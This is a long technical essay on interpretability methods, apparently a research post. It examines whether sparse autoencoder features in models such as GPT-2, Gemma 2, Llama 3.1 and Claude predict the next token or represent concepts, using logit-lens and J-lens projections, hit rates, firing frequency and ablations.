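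Words of more than one token complicate the test. A motor feature for such a word may promote only its first piece, and a hit on that piece doesn't show which word the feature was helping to write. A tokenizer may also split a word differently when it has a capital letter or follows a line break, so the list may need room for several first pieces. Numbers are a harder case. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda points out that many models give each digit its own token, yet probably have a direction for a number such as twenty-two. A feature for twenty-two might have "2" on its list, and the test would then count a hit before any number beginning with 2.

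The test would probably also miss a feature that promotes past-tense verbs in general, because a list of ten tokens covers only a small share of the verbs that follow. Other features promote different words in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied these in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). For each context in which a feature was active, they removed the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how the model's final scores changed. These changes rarely all pointed in roughly the same direction, as they would if the feature always promoted the same words.

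Part of the variation came from what Hoang and colleagues call pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying. In one of their tasks, a prompt contains a series of random words followed by a target word, and later repeats the series so that the model has to supply the target again. A feature that helps with this fires just before the answer, but the answer differs between groups of prompts, so no fixed list of ten tokens can describe the feature. Only four or five features in each of three dictionaries of about 65,000 met the study's criteria for this task. A rule-completion task with made-up words yielded between 20 and 78. These numbers come from narrow tasks and don't show how common such features are in ordinary text.

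These misses probably make little difference to the count of peaked features in Claude. Features that promote a whole class of words, or a different word each time, usually fail the κ threshold anyway. Features that suppress a word are more of a problem because they can pass it. The suppressed word is at the bottom of the ranking, and the ten tokens at the top may be unrelated to the feature's function. If so, the feature's hit rate stays near chance, and the rule classifies the feature as non-motor.

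Reading both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens would reveal such a feature. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a later study that uses the J-lens to interpret directions, reports both. Counting the tokens that come next would still not detect suppression, because a word that the feature successfully suppresses does not appear in the model's output.

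The list also doesn't quite match what the test checks, because the J-lens counts effects at later positions while the test looks only at the next token. Nanda notes that J-lens variants limited to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that the rest of the J-lens's advantage comes from later tokens. Later tokens help to find concepts, but they may push a feature's immediate target off the list of ten. A list based only on the present position would fit the test better. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a way to separate the J-lens's short-horizon predictions from its concept predictions. The method is meant to recover intermediate concepts more accurately, but the short-horizon part could also supply the list for a next-token test.

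### The actual text or the model's prediction

The test could use the model's own prediction in place of the token that an author happened to write. Let T be the feature's list and pⱼ the total probability that the model gives to the tokens in T after the j-th activation. The two scores are

text score = (number of activations followed by a token in T) / n

prediction score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

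If the model's probabilities match the frequencies of real text, both scores have the same expected value. The prediction score varies less, because it gives partial credit for a word that was likely but did not appear.

Suppose the model gives the ten tokens a total probability of 8 percent after each of 50 activations. The prediction score is then exactly 8 percent, below the 10 percent threshold, but the text score would exceed the threshold by chance in about 21 percent of samples. If the probability were 12 percent each time, the prediction score would always flag the feature, while the text score would miss it in about 44 percent of samples.

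A cruder version checks only whether the model's most likely token is on the list. This handles synonyms badly. If the model gives "movie" 45 percent and "film" 40 percent, a feature that promotes "film" but not "movie" scores zero, although its prediction score is 40 percent.

The two scores can also differ for reasons other than chance. A model trained further as an assistant may no longer predict ordinary web text accurately, so its probabilities could be systematically too high or too low for some words. On text that the model sampled from its own probabilities, the scores agree on average. The actual text is better evidence in one respect, because people wrote it without any influence from the feature. The model's prediction already includes the contributions of the feature and all other active features.

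Neither score solves the problem with the "dog" feature, because the model predicts "dog" more often than usual in a passage about dogs, whether or not this feature is responsible. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) suggests a possible remedy. It reports that the logit lens at a given position mostly shows the model's next-token prediction, and it removes that prediction by comparing prompts that share it. For example, "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is" both lead the model to predict "is" after "Japan", so the difference between the two prompts at "Japan" leaves what the model has stored about capitals or currencies. One token later the predictions differ, and the comparison gives capital cities in one direction and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" in the other.

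A researcher could use the same kind of matching to sort features. They would find pairs of positions where the model gives "dog" the same probability, one in a passage about dogs and the other in a set phrase such as "it's a dog-eat-dog world". A content feature should fire mainly in the passages about dogs, while a motor feature should fire about equally in both contexts, because "dog" is equally likely to come next. This would take more preparation than the 10 percent rule, since the researcher has to know which concept to match for.

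### What the strongest activations leave out

All these variations still judge a feature only by its strongest activations. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has about 10,000 activations in a corpus of 100 million tokens, and the top 50 are half a percent of them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists misleading assumptions that such examples encourage, including the belief that they represent a unit's behaviour.

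*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption can be wrong. BERT is an earlier language model from Google that produces representations of whole sentences. The researchers ran sentences from four collections through it and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each group of top sentences looked like good evidence for a different interpretation of the neuron.

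Two people independently found a common theme in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 percent of randomly chosen sets. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different themes across the four collections, and random directions produced themes about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each collection covering a narrow range of English and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. As a result, any direction will have a cluster of related sentences at its far end.

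The next-token rule avoids one part of this illusion because it counts matches with a fixed list, so no one has to judge whether the examples share a theme. But its result still depends on the corpus. In a collection of traffic law, the strongest activations of a "limit" feature might often fall on "speed" just before "limit", and the rule would classify it as a motor feature. In mathematics papers, the same feature might fire on "strictly positive" and be classified as a content feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, which would also reveal features whose classification changes with the source.

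Motor features may be somewhat safer in this respect. Neo and colleagues drew their prompts from the Pile, which includes books, code and academic writing, to see token-predicting neurons in different contexts. A neuron for "go" fired after "baseball stadiums can come and". Different attention heads activated a neuron for "number" in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and in phrases such as "passport number". For each neuron, the contexts share the word that follows, and this should remain true in a new corpus.

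A feature with two functions is harder to detect. Zhang and Wang imagine one that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01 percent of tokens. They show that a random sample of text may contain neither trigger, and such a sample can't reveal that an explanation mentioning only one is wrong. The next-token test has a related weakness. If the feature fires more strongly on "Los" than on anything to do with Socrates, all 50 top activations may come before "Angeles". The feature then counts as motor under the rule, and its response to Socrates never appears in the data. Gurnee and colleagues warn that SAE features may combine representations that belong in the J-space with others that don't, so Claude's dictionary could well contain such mixtures.

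In principle, top examples can mislead even without such a mixture. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study of image models, argues that someone could construct a network whose most activating natural images give a false idea of what a unit does. A function's behaviour at its maximum barely restricts its behaviour elsewhere. No number of top activations can therefore rule the problem out, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

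A more informative test would sort all of a feature's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate a hit rate for 50 examples from each. A feature for the city of Los Angeles might have a hit rate of 90 percent in the strongest group and almost zero in the groups where it fires on "Hollywood". A feature that only predicts the rest of the name should keep a rate well above chance in the weaker groups. Its rate will probably decline too, because a weak activation often means that the model assigns the word a lower probability, so a single threshold is not enough to compare the groups.

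Later work has used the J-lens, but not necessarily the rule. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* interprets a direction in two ways, by approximating it with a few J-lens vectors and by ranking tokens. Neither method uses the text that follows an activation. However, researchers outside Anthropic now have the materials to test the rule. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for examining the inside of language models, offers J-lenses for 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and SAEs for some Gemma models are also public. With a lens and an SAE for the same model, a researcher could try several thresholds, repeat the test on a second corpus and compare the results with human judgments of the examples.

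## Why rare firing does not settle the matter

A feature's activation frequency is the share of token positions at which it fires at all. For feature i over N positions,

pᵢ = (number of positions t where fᵢ(xₜ) > 0) / N

Researchers can compute a feature's firing rate in the same pass that finds its top activations, but the rate alone cannot distinguish next-token features from content features. That distinction depends on the token at t + 1, which the formula for firing rate does not include.

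### Two features that each fire 100 times

Suppose the token "quorum" appears 100 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A next-token feature that fires just before each appearance fires 100 times. A content feature for the rules on how many members a meeting needs might fire on five tokens in each of 20 passages, in phrases such as "at least half the members present". It would also fire 100 times, but "quorum" might be the next token in only three of those cases.

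| Feature | "quorum" comes next | Another token comes next | Total firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Content | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Both features have an activation frequency of 0.001 percent. The frequency depends only on the last column, while the features differ in the first two.

Frequency does put a limit on the hit rate. Let b be the share of positions at which the next token is on a feature's list, p the feature's frequency, and h its hit rate over all activations. The hits can't outnumber the appearances of the listed tokens, so

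h ≤ b / p

In the example b and p are equal, so h could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If a feature fires less often than its words appear, the limit is above 100 percent, so it constrains only features that fire more often than their words appear. If "limit" and its variants appear once in 20,000 tokens and a feature for them fires once in 1,000, at most 5 percent of its activations can come just before one of those words. Its 50 strongest activations could still all come before them, and the next-token rule uses only the strongest. Rare firing is therefore not evidence for a motor role, even though frequent firing can be evidence against one.

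How rarely a feature fires depends largely on how rare its word or subject is. If commas and legal text each make up 4 percent of a 10-million-token corpus, a next-token feature for commas and a content feature that stays on throughout legal text both fire 400,000 times.

### Frequency and strength in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues did find a link between frequency and peaked projections in Claude. They recalculated the share of features with a high κ after weighting the features, in one version by how often each fires and in another by its total activation. Write J for the set of peaked features and aᵢ for the average activation of feature i when it is on. The weighted shares are

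share of firings = Σ(i in J) pᵢ / Σ(all i) pᵢ

share of activation = Σ(i in J) pᵢaᵢ / Σ(all i) pᵢaᵢ

Suppose peaked features made up 15 percent of the dictionary, 10 percent of firings and 14 percent of activation. The average peaked feature would then fire two-thirds as often as the average feature, and its activations would be 1.4 times as strong. These numbers are invented, but J-space features in Claude do fire more strongly than average and, at least in the second half of the workspace layers, less often. The workspace layers run from about 38 to 92 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the second half begins near 65.

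Gurnee and colleagues consider rare, strong firing consistent with ignition, the idea in workspace theory that something either enters the workspace fully or stays out. In a separate experiment, they gave Claude an input embedding that mixed two concepts. By about halfway through the model, the J-space part of its activity had mostly settled on one concept or the other. But we can't tell from rare, strong firing which kind of feature produces it, because a motor feature could also stay off until its word is due and then fire strongly.

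The difference in averages is also weak evidence about any single feature. Suppose 15 percent of features are peaked, and that half of these fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, compared with 40 percent of the others. A feature that rare would have an 18 percent chance of being peaked, only slightly above the 15 percent for a random feature. And a peaked feature could still be either a content feature or a motor feature.

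A few very frequent features can also distort an average. In a dictionary of 1,000 features where 995 fire on one token in 10,000 and five fire on a fifth of all tokens, the average frequency is about 0.11 percent, 11 times that of a typical feature. Any group without those five would look unusually rare compared with that average, even though its members fire as often as nearly every other feature in the dictionary.

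### Features that fire on a tenth of all tokens

SAE dictionaries contain such frequent features, and researchers long suspected that they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied them mainly in Gemma 2 2B, with some checks in GPT-2. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens.

One experiment tested whether training creates dense features. It started with an SAE from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The subspace spanned by this SAE's dense features was removed from the model's activations, and a new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense features. When the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features was removed instead, dense features formed again. If training alone produced them, they should have formed in both cases. The result was the same for dictionaries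 of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

The experiment is better evidence for the subspace than for the individual features in it. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the subspace stays the same when an SAE is trained from different random starting values, but the individual features do not. Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoders and decoders. An SAE activation can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two features, one for each sign, to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If the quantity is almost always present, each feature can fire on up to about half of all tokens.

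Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features by function:

- Position features follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Those for sentences and paragraphs are most common before layer 10.
- Part-of-speech features, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Context-binding features, in the middle layers, stay on over long stretches of text about one thing, but what that thing is changes from text to text.
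- Entropy features affect how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter.
- One further pair follows the direction in which the activations vary most, and has no obvious meaning.

The context-binding features show that features related to subject matter can also be dense. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked another language model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. These features have no fixed concept, so they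 are not content features in the usual sense, but they don't predict a particular word either.

The entropy features affect the output without favouring any word. Much of their encoder weight lies in directions that the unembedding hardly uses. Activity in those directions lengthens the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation then shrinks the rest of the vector, which flattens the prediction. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these features, the model's predictions became more concentrated, but much less so when they held the normalisation fixed. Features with this kind of encoder make up 40 percent of the dense features at layer 25, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless fragments.

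The alphabet features are the clearest evidence that output-related features can fire often or rarely. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 features for which at least 90 of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens began with the same character, and only 21 of these features were dense.

| Start of the affected tokens | Activation frequency | Share of 100 tokens with the same first letter |
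|---|---|---|
| t | 16% | 99% |
| r | 16% | 98% |
| sl | 0.6% | 95% |
| br | 0.6% | 91% |

The feature for "r" fires about 27 times as often as the one for "br", although they have much the same function. Sun and colleagues attribute the range of frequencies to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones. How often an output feature fires therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides the vocabulary. The dense alphabet features aren't motor features in the strict sense, because they affect a large class of tokens. If tokens beginning with "r" make up 4 percent of a text and a feature fires on 16 percent of positions, at most a quarter of its firings can come just before one of those tokens.

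In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense features is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and entropy features become more common. This doesn't conflict with the lower frequency of J-space features in Claude, because those two layers would be at 96 and 100 on the scale that Gurnee and colleagues use, beyond the workspace layers.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and their classification covers one model at one dictionary size. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest of 30 million features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks. They found plausible meanings for six. One of these fires where a sentence or clause could end, which is close to a prediction of punctuation.

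Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind view dense features less favourably, saying they often seem uninterpretable. They attribute these features to the usual sparsity penalty, which depends only on average firing frequency, so one feature that fires on 20 percent of tokens incurs the same penalty as 200 features that each fire on 0.1 percent. A further penalty on squared frequency weighs far more heavily on the dense feature, and adding it removed most dense features in Gemma 2 9B with only a small loss of reconstruction accuracy. Both findings can be true if the model carries information at nearly every position, as the retraining experiment indicates, and the penalty determines whether an SAE represents it with one dense feature or many rare ones. The same output signal could then look frequent in one dictionary and rare in another.

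### Features for the token just read

A rare feature may also be neither a content feature nor a motor feature. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that between 35 and 45 percent of features in a set of public SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, the figure is almost 70 percent. The first 21 features at layer 8 include ones for "Pier", "told", "recipe" and "example". A feature that fires on "recipe" fires after the word has appeared, so it isn't predicting the word, and it may stay off in a cooking passage that never uses the word.

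Dooms and Wilhelm explain these features by the training data. An SAE sees some short sequences more than a million times as often as others, and the residual stream at a position closely resembles what the model would produce from the last few tokens alone. Learning common tokens by heart is therefore an efficient way to reduce the reconstruction error. As a remedy, they added a table with one learned vector per token, so that the reconstruction becomes

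x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + v(token)

where v(token) is the table's entry for the current token. In the SAEs they trained this way, fewer than 5 percent of features responded strongly to any single token on its own.

Their test probably overstates the number of pure token detectors. They gave the model one token at a time, and 76 percent of the features at layer 8 fired on at least one token by itself. But a content feature for cooking might well fire on "recipe" alone and on many other things too. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition. One word, with its variants, had to make up at least 60 percent of a feature's top 20 activating tokens. The strongest activation had to exceed the second by a clear margin, and the token had to be a whole word. In GPT-2 Small, only 364 features passed, 91 percent of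 them in the first layer. Without the whole-word condition, 4,227 passed.

These detectors can have misleading projections. For 89 percent of the features that met the strict definition, the token that activated them most was also the top token under the logit lens, compared with 12 percent of other features. A detector for "recipe" could therefore have a peaked projection with "recipe" at the top. It would nearly always fail the next-token rule, because a text seldom has the same word twice in a row, so it would remain among the peaked non-motor features. Deleting a detector also usually lowered the model's score for its token, so a feature can make a word more likely even if it fires only once the word is already there. The largest direct effects were in late layers.

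The problem persists in larger models. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and allowed an average of 128 to be active per token. The average feature therefore fires on one token in 512, whatever it represents. In a random sample of 1,000 features, only 17.2 percent passed a test for high-level concepts. A feature passed if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. When Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on averages over stretches of text, 34.8 percent passed.

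### What frequency is still good for

Frequency helps us judge how much of a model's activity a set of features accounts for. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which nearly all features detect particular pairs of tokens, while a few uninterpretable ones do all the reconstruction. An average over features would make this dictionary look easy to interpret. Weighting each feature by its frequency would show that most activations on an ordinary text come from features with no explanation.

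How often a feature fires also determines how much text a test needs. If a feature fires once in 100,000 tokens, it takes about 20 million tokens to collect 200 activations, enough to eliminate most chance errors in the next-token rule. Testing ten levels of activation strength with 50 examples each would take at least 50 million tokens.

Two features that fire equally often can still differ in how their firings cluster. In the "quorum" example, the content feature's 100 firings fall in 20 passages, while the motor feature fires wherever the word appears. Wang and colleagues measure this kind of clustering by calculating how often a feature fires in two neighbouring stretches of one document, then subtracting the rate for stretches from different documents. A high value would suggest a lasting subject, but the motor feature would also score high on a document that keeps using the word "quorum".

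## Reading a feature's role from its weights in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Measuring hit rates and activation frequencies requires running a model on a large amount of text. A feature's weights can be read without any text, and since at least 2023 researchers have tried to infer from weights what individual parts of a model do. Much of the early work studied neurons in MLP blocks, whose input and output weights correspond roughly to the encoder and decoder of an SAE feature.

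### A neuron that predicts " an"

In 2023, Miller and Neo studied how GPT-2 predicts "an" rather than "a" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet written. They used GPT-2 Large because they couldn't find a prompt on which the smallest version favoured "an". When the prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave " an" (the token includes the space) a probability of 64 percent. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it favoured " a". They then reran the "lemon" prompt, replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from the "apple" prompt. Replacing the activation of a single neuron in layer 31 restored 50 percent of the difference between the scores for " an" and " a", while replacing the output of the layer's whole MLP block restored 49 percent.

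The neuron's behaviour on ordinary text and its output weights both fitted this result. It activated most strongly just before " an", and over about 10 million tokens, the model's top prediction was " an" more often at higher activations. Its output weights had a far larger dot product with " an" than with tokens such as " any" and " had".

Miller and Neo then worked in the opposite direction, using weights alone to search for neurons that predict a single token. One neuron that seemed to be for " though" also predicted " however". They refined the search to find neuron-token pairs in which each matched the other far better than it matched any alternative. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model's prediction of the token. They did not know whether weaker matches would show the same correlation.

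When Miller and Neo submitted the entry to a hackathon, Neel Nanda commented on the phrase "encoding for an" in its summary, which he thought suggested a neuron that fires on the word rather than one that predicts it. The weights could not have shown which was right, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so output weights that match " an" match it in both roles. Miller and Neo knew that the neuron predicts the word because they had looked at where it fires and what it does.

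### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this kind of analysis to every neuron in five versions of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting values. Gurnee is also the first author of the 2026 study of Claude. The team projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and summarised the scores with their variance, kurtosis and skew. Skew is the average third power of the standardised scores:

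skew = (1/N) Σ ((score − m) / σ)³

Skewness is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. The researchers used these statistics to recognise three types of neuron automatically.

| Type | Effect on the scores | Statistics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | raises a small set of related tokens | high kurtosis, positive skew | numbers from 1700 to 2050, used as years |
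| Suppression | lowers a small set of related tokens | high kurtosis, negative skew | tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | high variance | tokens with and without a space at the start |

Unlike κ, skew distinguishes promotion from suppression. In the earlier example, where ten of 100,000 tokens are at 25, the skew is about 1.4. If those ten are at −25 instead, it is about −1.4. A count of peaked features could therefore leave out most suppressing features by requiring a positive skew, although the description of the 15 percent figure for Claude includes no such condition.

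In GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common from the middle of the model onwards, until a much larger number of suppression neurons appeared at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in five Pythia models, which they included to check that GPT-2's shared matrix was not the cause. They described all these neurons as carrying out an action instead of representing something, and compared them to motor neurons.

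They also found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token in the text does belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire where a year is plausible but not certain, perhaps to offset other neurons that raise those scores too much. The next-token test could therefore be adapted to detect suppressing features, which may have a high hit rate for their ten lowest-scoring tokens on text written by people, though not on the model's own output.

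The three types have no natural boundaries. For gated neurons, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then set the kurtosis threshold for prediction neurons high enough that no neuron belonged to both groups. That threshold was an excess kurtosis of about 231, whereas the earlier work on GPT-2 had plotted the skew of neurons with a kurtosis above 10. The models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the share of neurons called "prediction neurons" clearly depends on such choices. Gated neurons also need a correction for sign, because a negative activation turns promotion into suppression. SAE activations are never negative, so the sign of the skew is enough to tell whether an SAE feature promotes or suppresses tokens.

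### From a sign of prediction to a sign of a concept

Arad and colleagues credit Bloom and Lin (2024) with the idea of applying the logit lens to SAE features. Bloom and Lin calculated the skew, kurtosis and standard deviation of the projections for features at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, and looked for counterparts to the three types of neuron. Features with a high kurtosis and a low standard deviation promoted specific tokens or small sets of tokens, most conspicuously closing brackets and quotation marks. Other features promoted larger classes, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs ending in "-ing". Bloom and Lin did not set thresholds or count the features of each type.

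To name the class a feature promotes, they borrowed a test from biology. It ranks all tokens by score and keeps a running total down the ranking, which rises at each token in a chosen set and falls at each token outside it. If the total climbs steeply near the top, the feature promotes the set. Using a set of 300 common girls' names, they found a feature that also promoted names outside the set, such as " Nicole" and " Louise". On text, this feature often fires on a girl's name that is already in the text, and most strongly on the second part of a name that the tokenizer splits, such as "ole" in "Carole", so the test result alone does not show that the feature predicts girls' names.

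In this work on GPT-2, a peaked projection was a sign of next-token prediction. Two years later, the study of Claude used the same statistic to look for concepts, and its researchers had to remove next-token features from the results. The change of lens partly explains this reversal. The logit lens measures a feature's direct effect on the output, and few layers remain near the end of GPT-2 to alter that effect, so a peak there means the feature promotes particular next words. A J-lens peak halfway through Claude may come from a word that the model uses later or never writes.

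The girls' names feature suggests that the logit lens is not the whole explanation, because the lens also gave a coherent list for this feature, which fires on names instead of before them. In these studies, "prediction" describes how a feature's direction changes the token scores. Whether the feature is active when the word is due is a separate question, though the term makes it easy to assume that it is. Bloom and Lin left open whether researchers could distinguish features that help predict later tokens from those that help predict the next one.

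### Two lists for every feature

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the encoder as well as the decoder. They analysed public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and made two projections of each feature. The output scores come from the logit lens, and the input scores apply the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token, to the encoder:

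input scores = E · eᵢ

A token has a high input score if its embedding points in the direction the encoder responds to, so that token should tend to activate the feature.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if one of these lists is concentrated on a coherent group of tokens. They considered 23 measures of this and chose three that overlapped only moderately:

- Spelling similarity compares every pair among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For each pair, it is 1 minus the number of single-letter changes that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Limit" and "limits" with the same capitalisation differ by one letter in six, so their similarity is 0.83.
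- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, and is high if the model itself represents the tokens as alike.
- Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. After a softmax gives these tokens probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀, the entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. It is zero if one token has all the probability and ln 100, or about 4.605, if all are equal.

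A feature passes if both similarities are high enough and the entropy is low enough. Since none of the measures had a natural cutoff, Liu and Deng used the median feature two-thirds of the way through each model as the standard for the output lists and applied it to all other layers. The last column of the table below gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy as the threshold.

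| Model | Spelling, at least | Cosine, at least | Entropy, at most | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 18 |

The spelling requirement is easy to meet. If five of the ten tokens are variants of one word, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the average over all 45 pairs is 10 × 0.8 / 45, or 0.178. That is enough in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, but slightly too low in Gemma 2 9B. A concept that a language expresses with several unrelated words is less likely to meet the requirement than one whose word has many forms.

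Entropy, unlike κ, depends on the scale of a model's scores. If every score doubles, κ stays the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change, but the softmax becomes more concentrated and the entropy falls. This may be one reason why the entropy threshold is so much looser in Llama. For the input lists, all three entropy thresholds lie within 0.01 of the maximum, so the half of the features that pass in the calibration layer may still spread the weight almost evenly over the 100 tokens. Passing the entropy criterion on the input side therefore doesn't mean that a feature responds to only a few tokens.

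### Pass rates by depth

With the output lists, an average of 24.0 percent of features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on setting the thresholds at the median. When Liu and Deng set each criterion so that three-quarters of the features at the calibration layer met it, about half of all features passed in both models. When only a quarter met each one, about 10 percent passed. The ranking of layers by pass rate was much more stable, and its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95 across this whole range of thresholds.

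In both Gemma models, pass rates are high in early layers, fall towards the middle and rise again near the end. The input lists give a similar curve, with averages of 24.7 and 25.2 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B separates the input and output roles that Gemma combines. With the output lists, almost no features pass in the first layers, but the rate climbs to over 50 percent at the last layer. With the input lists, the rate starts very high but falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the model. The two rates cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1 percent. Liu and Deng conclude that early features specialise in recognising input tokens and late features in predicting output tokens.

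The models differ because Llama has separate matrices for reading and writing tokens, while Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses one matrix for both. If an early feature in Gemma represents the token "recipe", which the model has just read, its output list will have "recipe" at the top even if the model is not about to write the word. In Llama, the same kind of feature produces a clear input list and a meaningless output list. The left arm of Gemma's U therefore probably consists largely of features for tokens the model has just read. Cho and colleagues' analysis of 3.9 million features supports this, since the features that respond to a single token were concentrated in layers 0 to 4 in Gemma.

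The right arm contains features with a clear output list in late layers. Many are presumably motor features, but the lists don't prove it, because a late content feature would pass the criteria in the same way. The fewest features pass in the middle of Gemma and around layer 11 in Llama. In Claude, by contrast, the share of features with a peaked J-lens projection begins to rise about a third of the way through the model. Part of this difference may be due to the logit lens, which is unreliable in layers whose coordinates differ from those of the last layer. A low pass rate in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that content features are rare there.

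### Checks with a judge and with ablation

In one of two checks on the classification, Liu and Deng showed Llama 3 70B Instruct the top five tokens of features that passed and features that failed, and asked whether each list had one coherent meaning. Over eight layers for each model and projection, with 2,000 features per layer, its answers matched the classification in about 90 to 94 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.83. But the failing features in the sample had all failed all three criteria, so the check left out features that failed only one or two, where disagreement is most likely. Llama also received only the token lists, without any text in which the features fire.

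The other check was an ablation. Liu and Deng took 100 features that had passed in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight layers of Llama. They found the prompt position where each feature fires most strongly, cut the prompt off there and removed the feature at that position by subtracting fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the residual stream. They then measured how much this changed the next-token score of the top token in the feature's output list. As a control, they removed a feature that had failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

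Removing the feature that had passed changed the score more than removing its control in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. The largest effect was at layer 40 of Gemma, near the end of the model.

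These results show that the features affect the tokens on their lists, but the control makes the gap look more informative than it is. If no later layer intervenes, removing feature i changes the score of token t by

Δₜ = −fᵢ(x) (uₜ · dᵢ) / s

where uₜ is the row of U for token t and s is the scale of the final normalisation. For the feature under test, t is the token with the highest projected score, so uₜ · dᵢ is as large as it can be. For the control, t is a token from another feature's list, and there is no reason for the product to be large. Most of the difference follows from how the researchers chose the token. What the ablation adds is evidence that later layers do not cancel the direct effect, which is useful to know for features in the middle of the model.

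The length of the removed vector also depends on the activation fᵢ(x). The feature under test is at its strongest on this prompt, whereas the control only has to be active. If their activations were 50 and 5, the removed vector would be ten times longer for the feature under test, even with decoder directions of equal length. A better control would match the feature under test on the product of activation and decoder length.

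### Why motor features pass

A motor feature for "limit" meets all the requirements. Its output list could contain "limit", "Limit", "limits" and "LIMIT", which have similar spellings and embeddings, and a few of these tokens could take nearly all the weight. Removing the feature when it fires after "breaking the speed" lowers the score for "limit".

The content feature for limits can have the same list, and it also passes the ablation check. Suppose it fires on "strictly positive", where the model gives "limit" a probability of one in 100,000. If removing the feature reduces this to one in 220,000, the score falls by about 0.8, as much as in the least affected layer. The check measures the change in a token's score, so a feature can pass even when the token is very unlikely both before and after the feature is removed.

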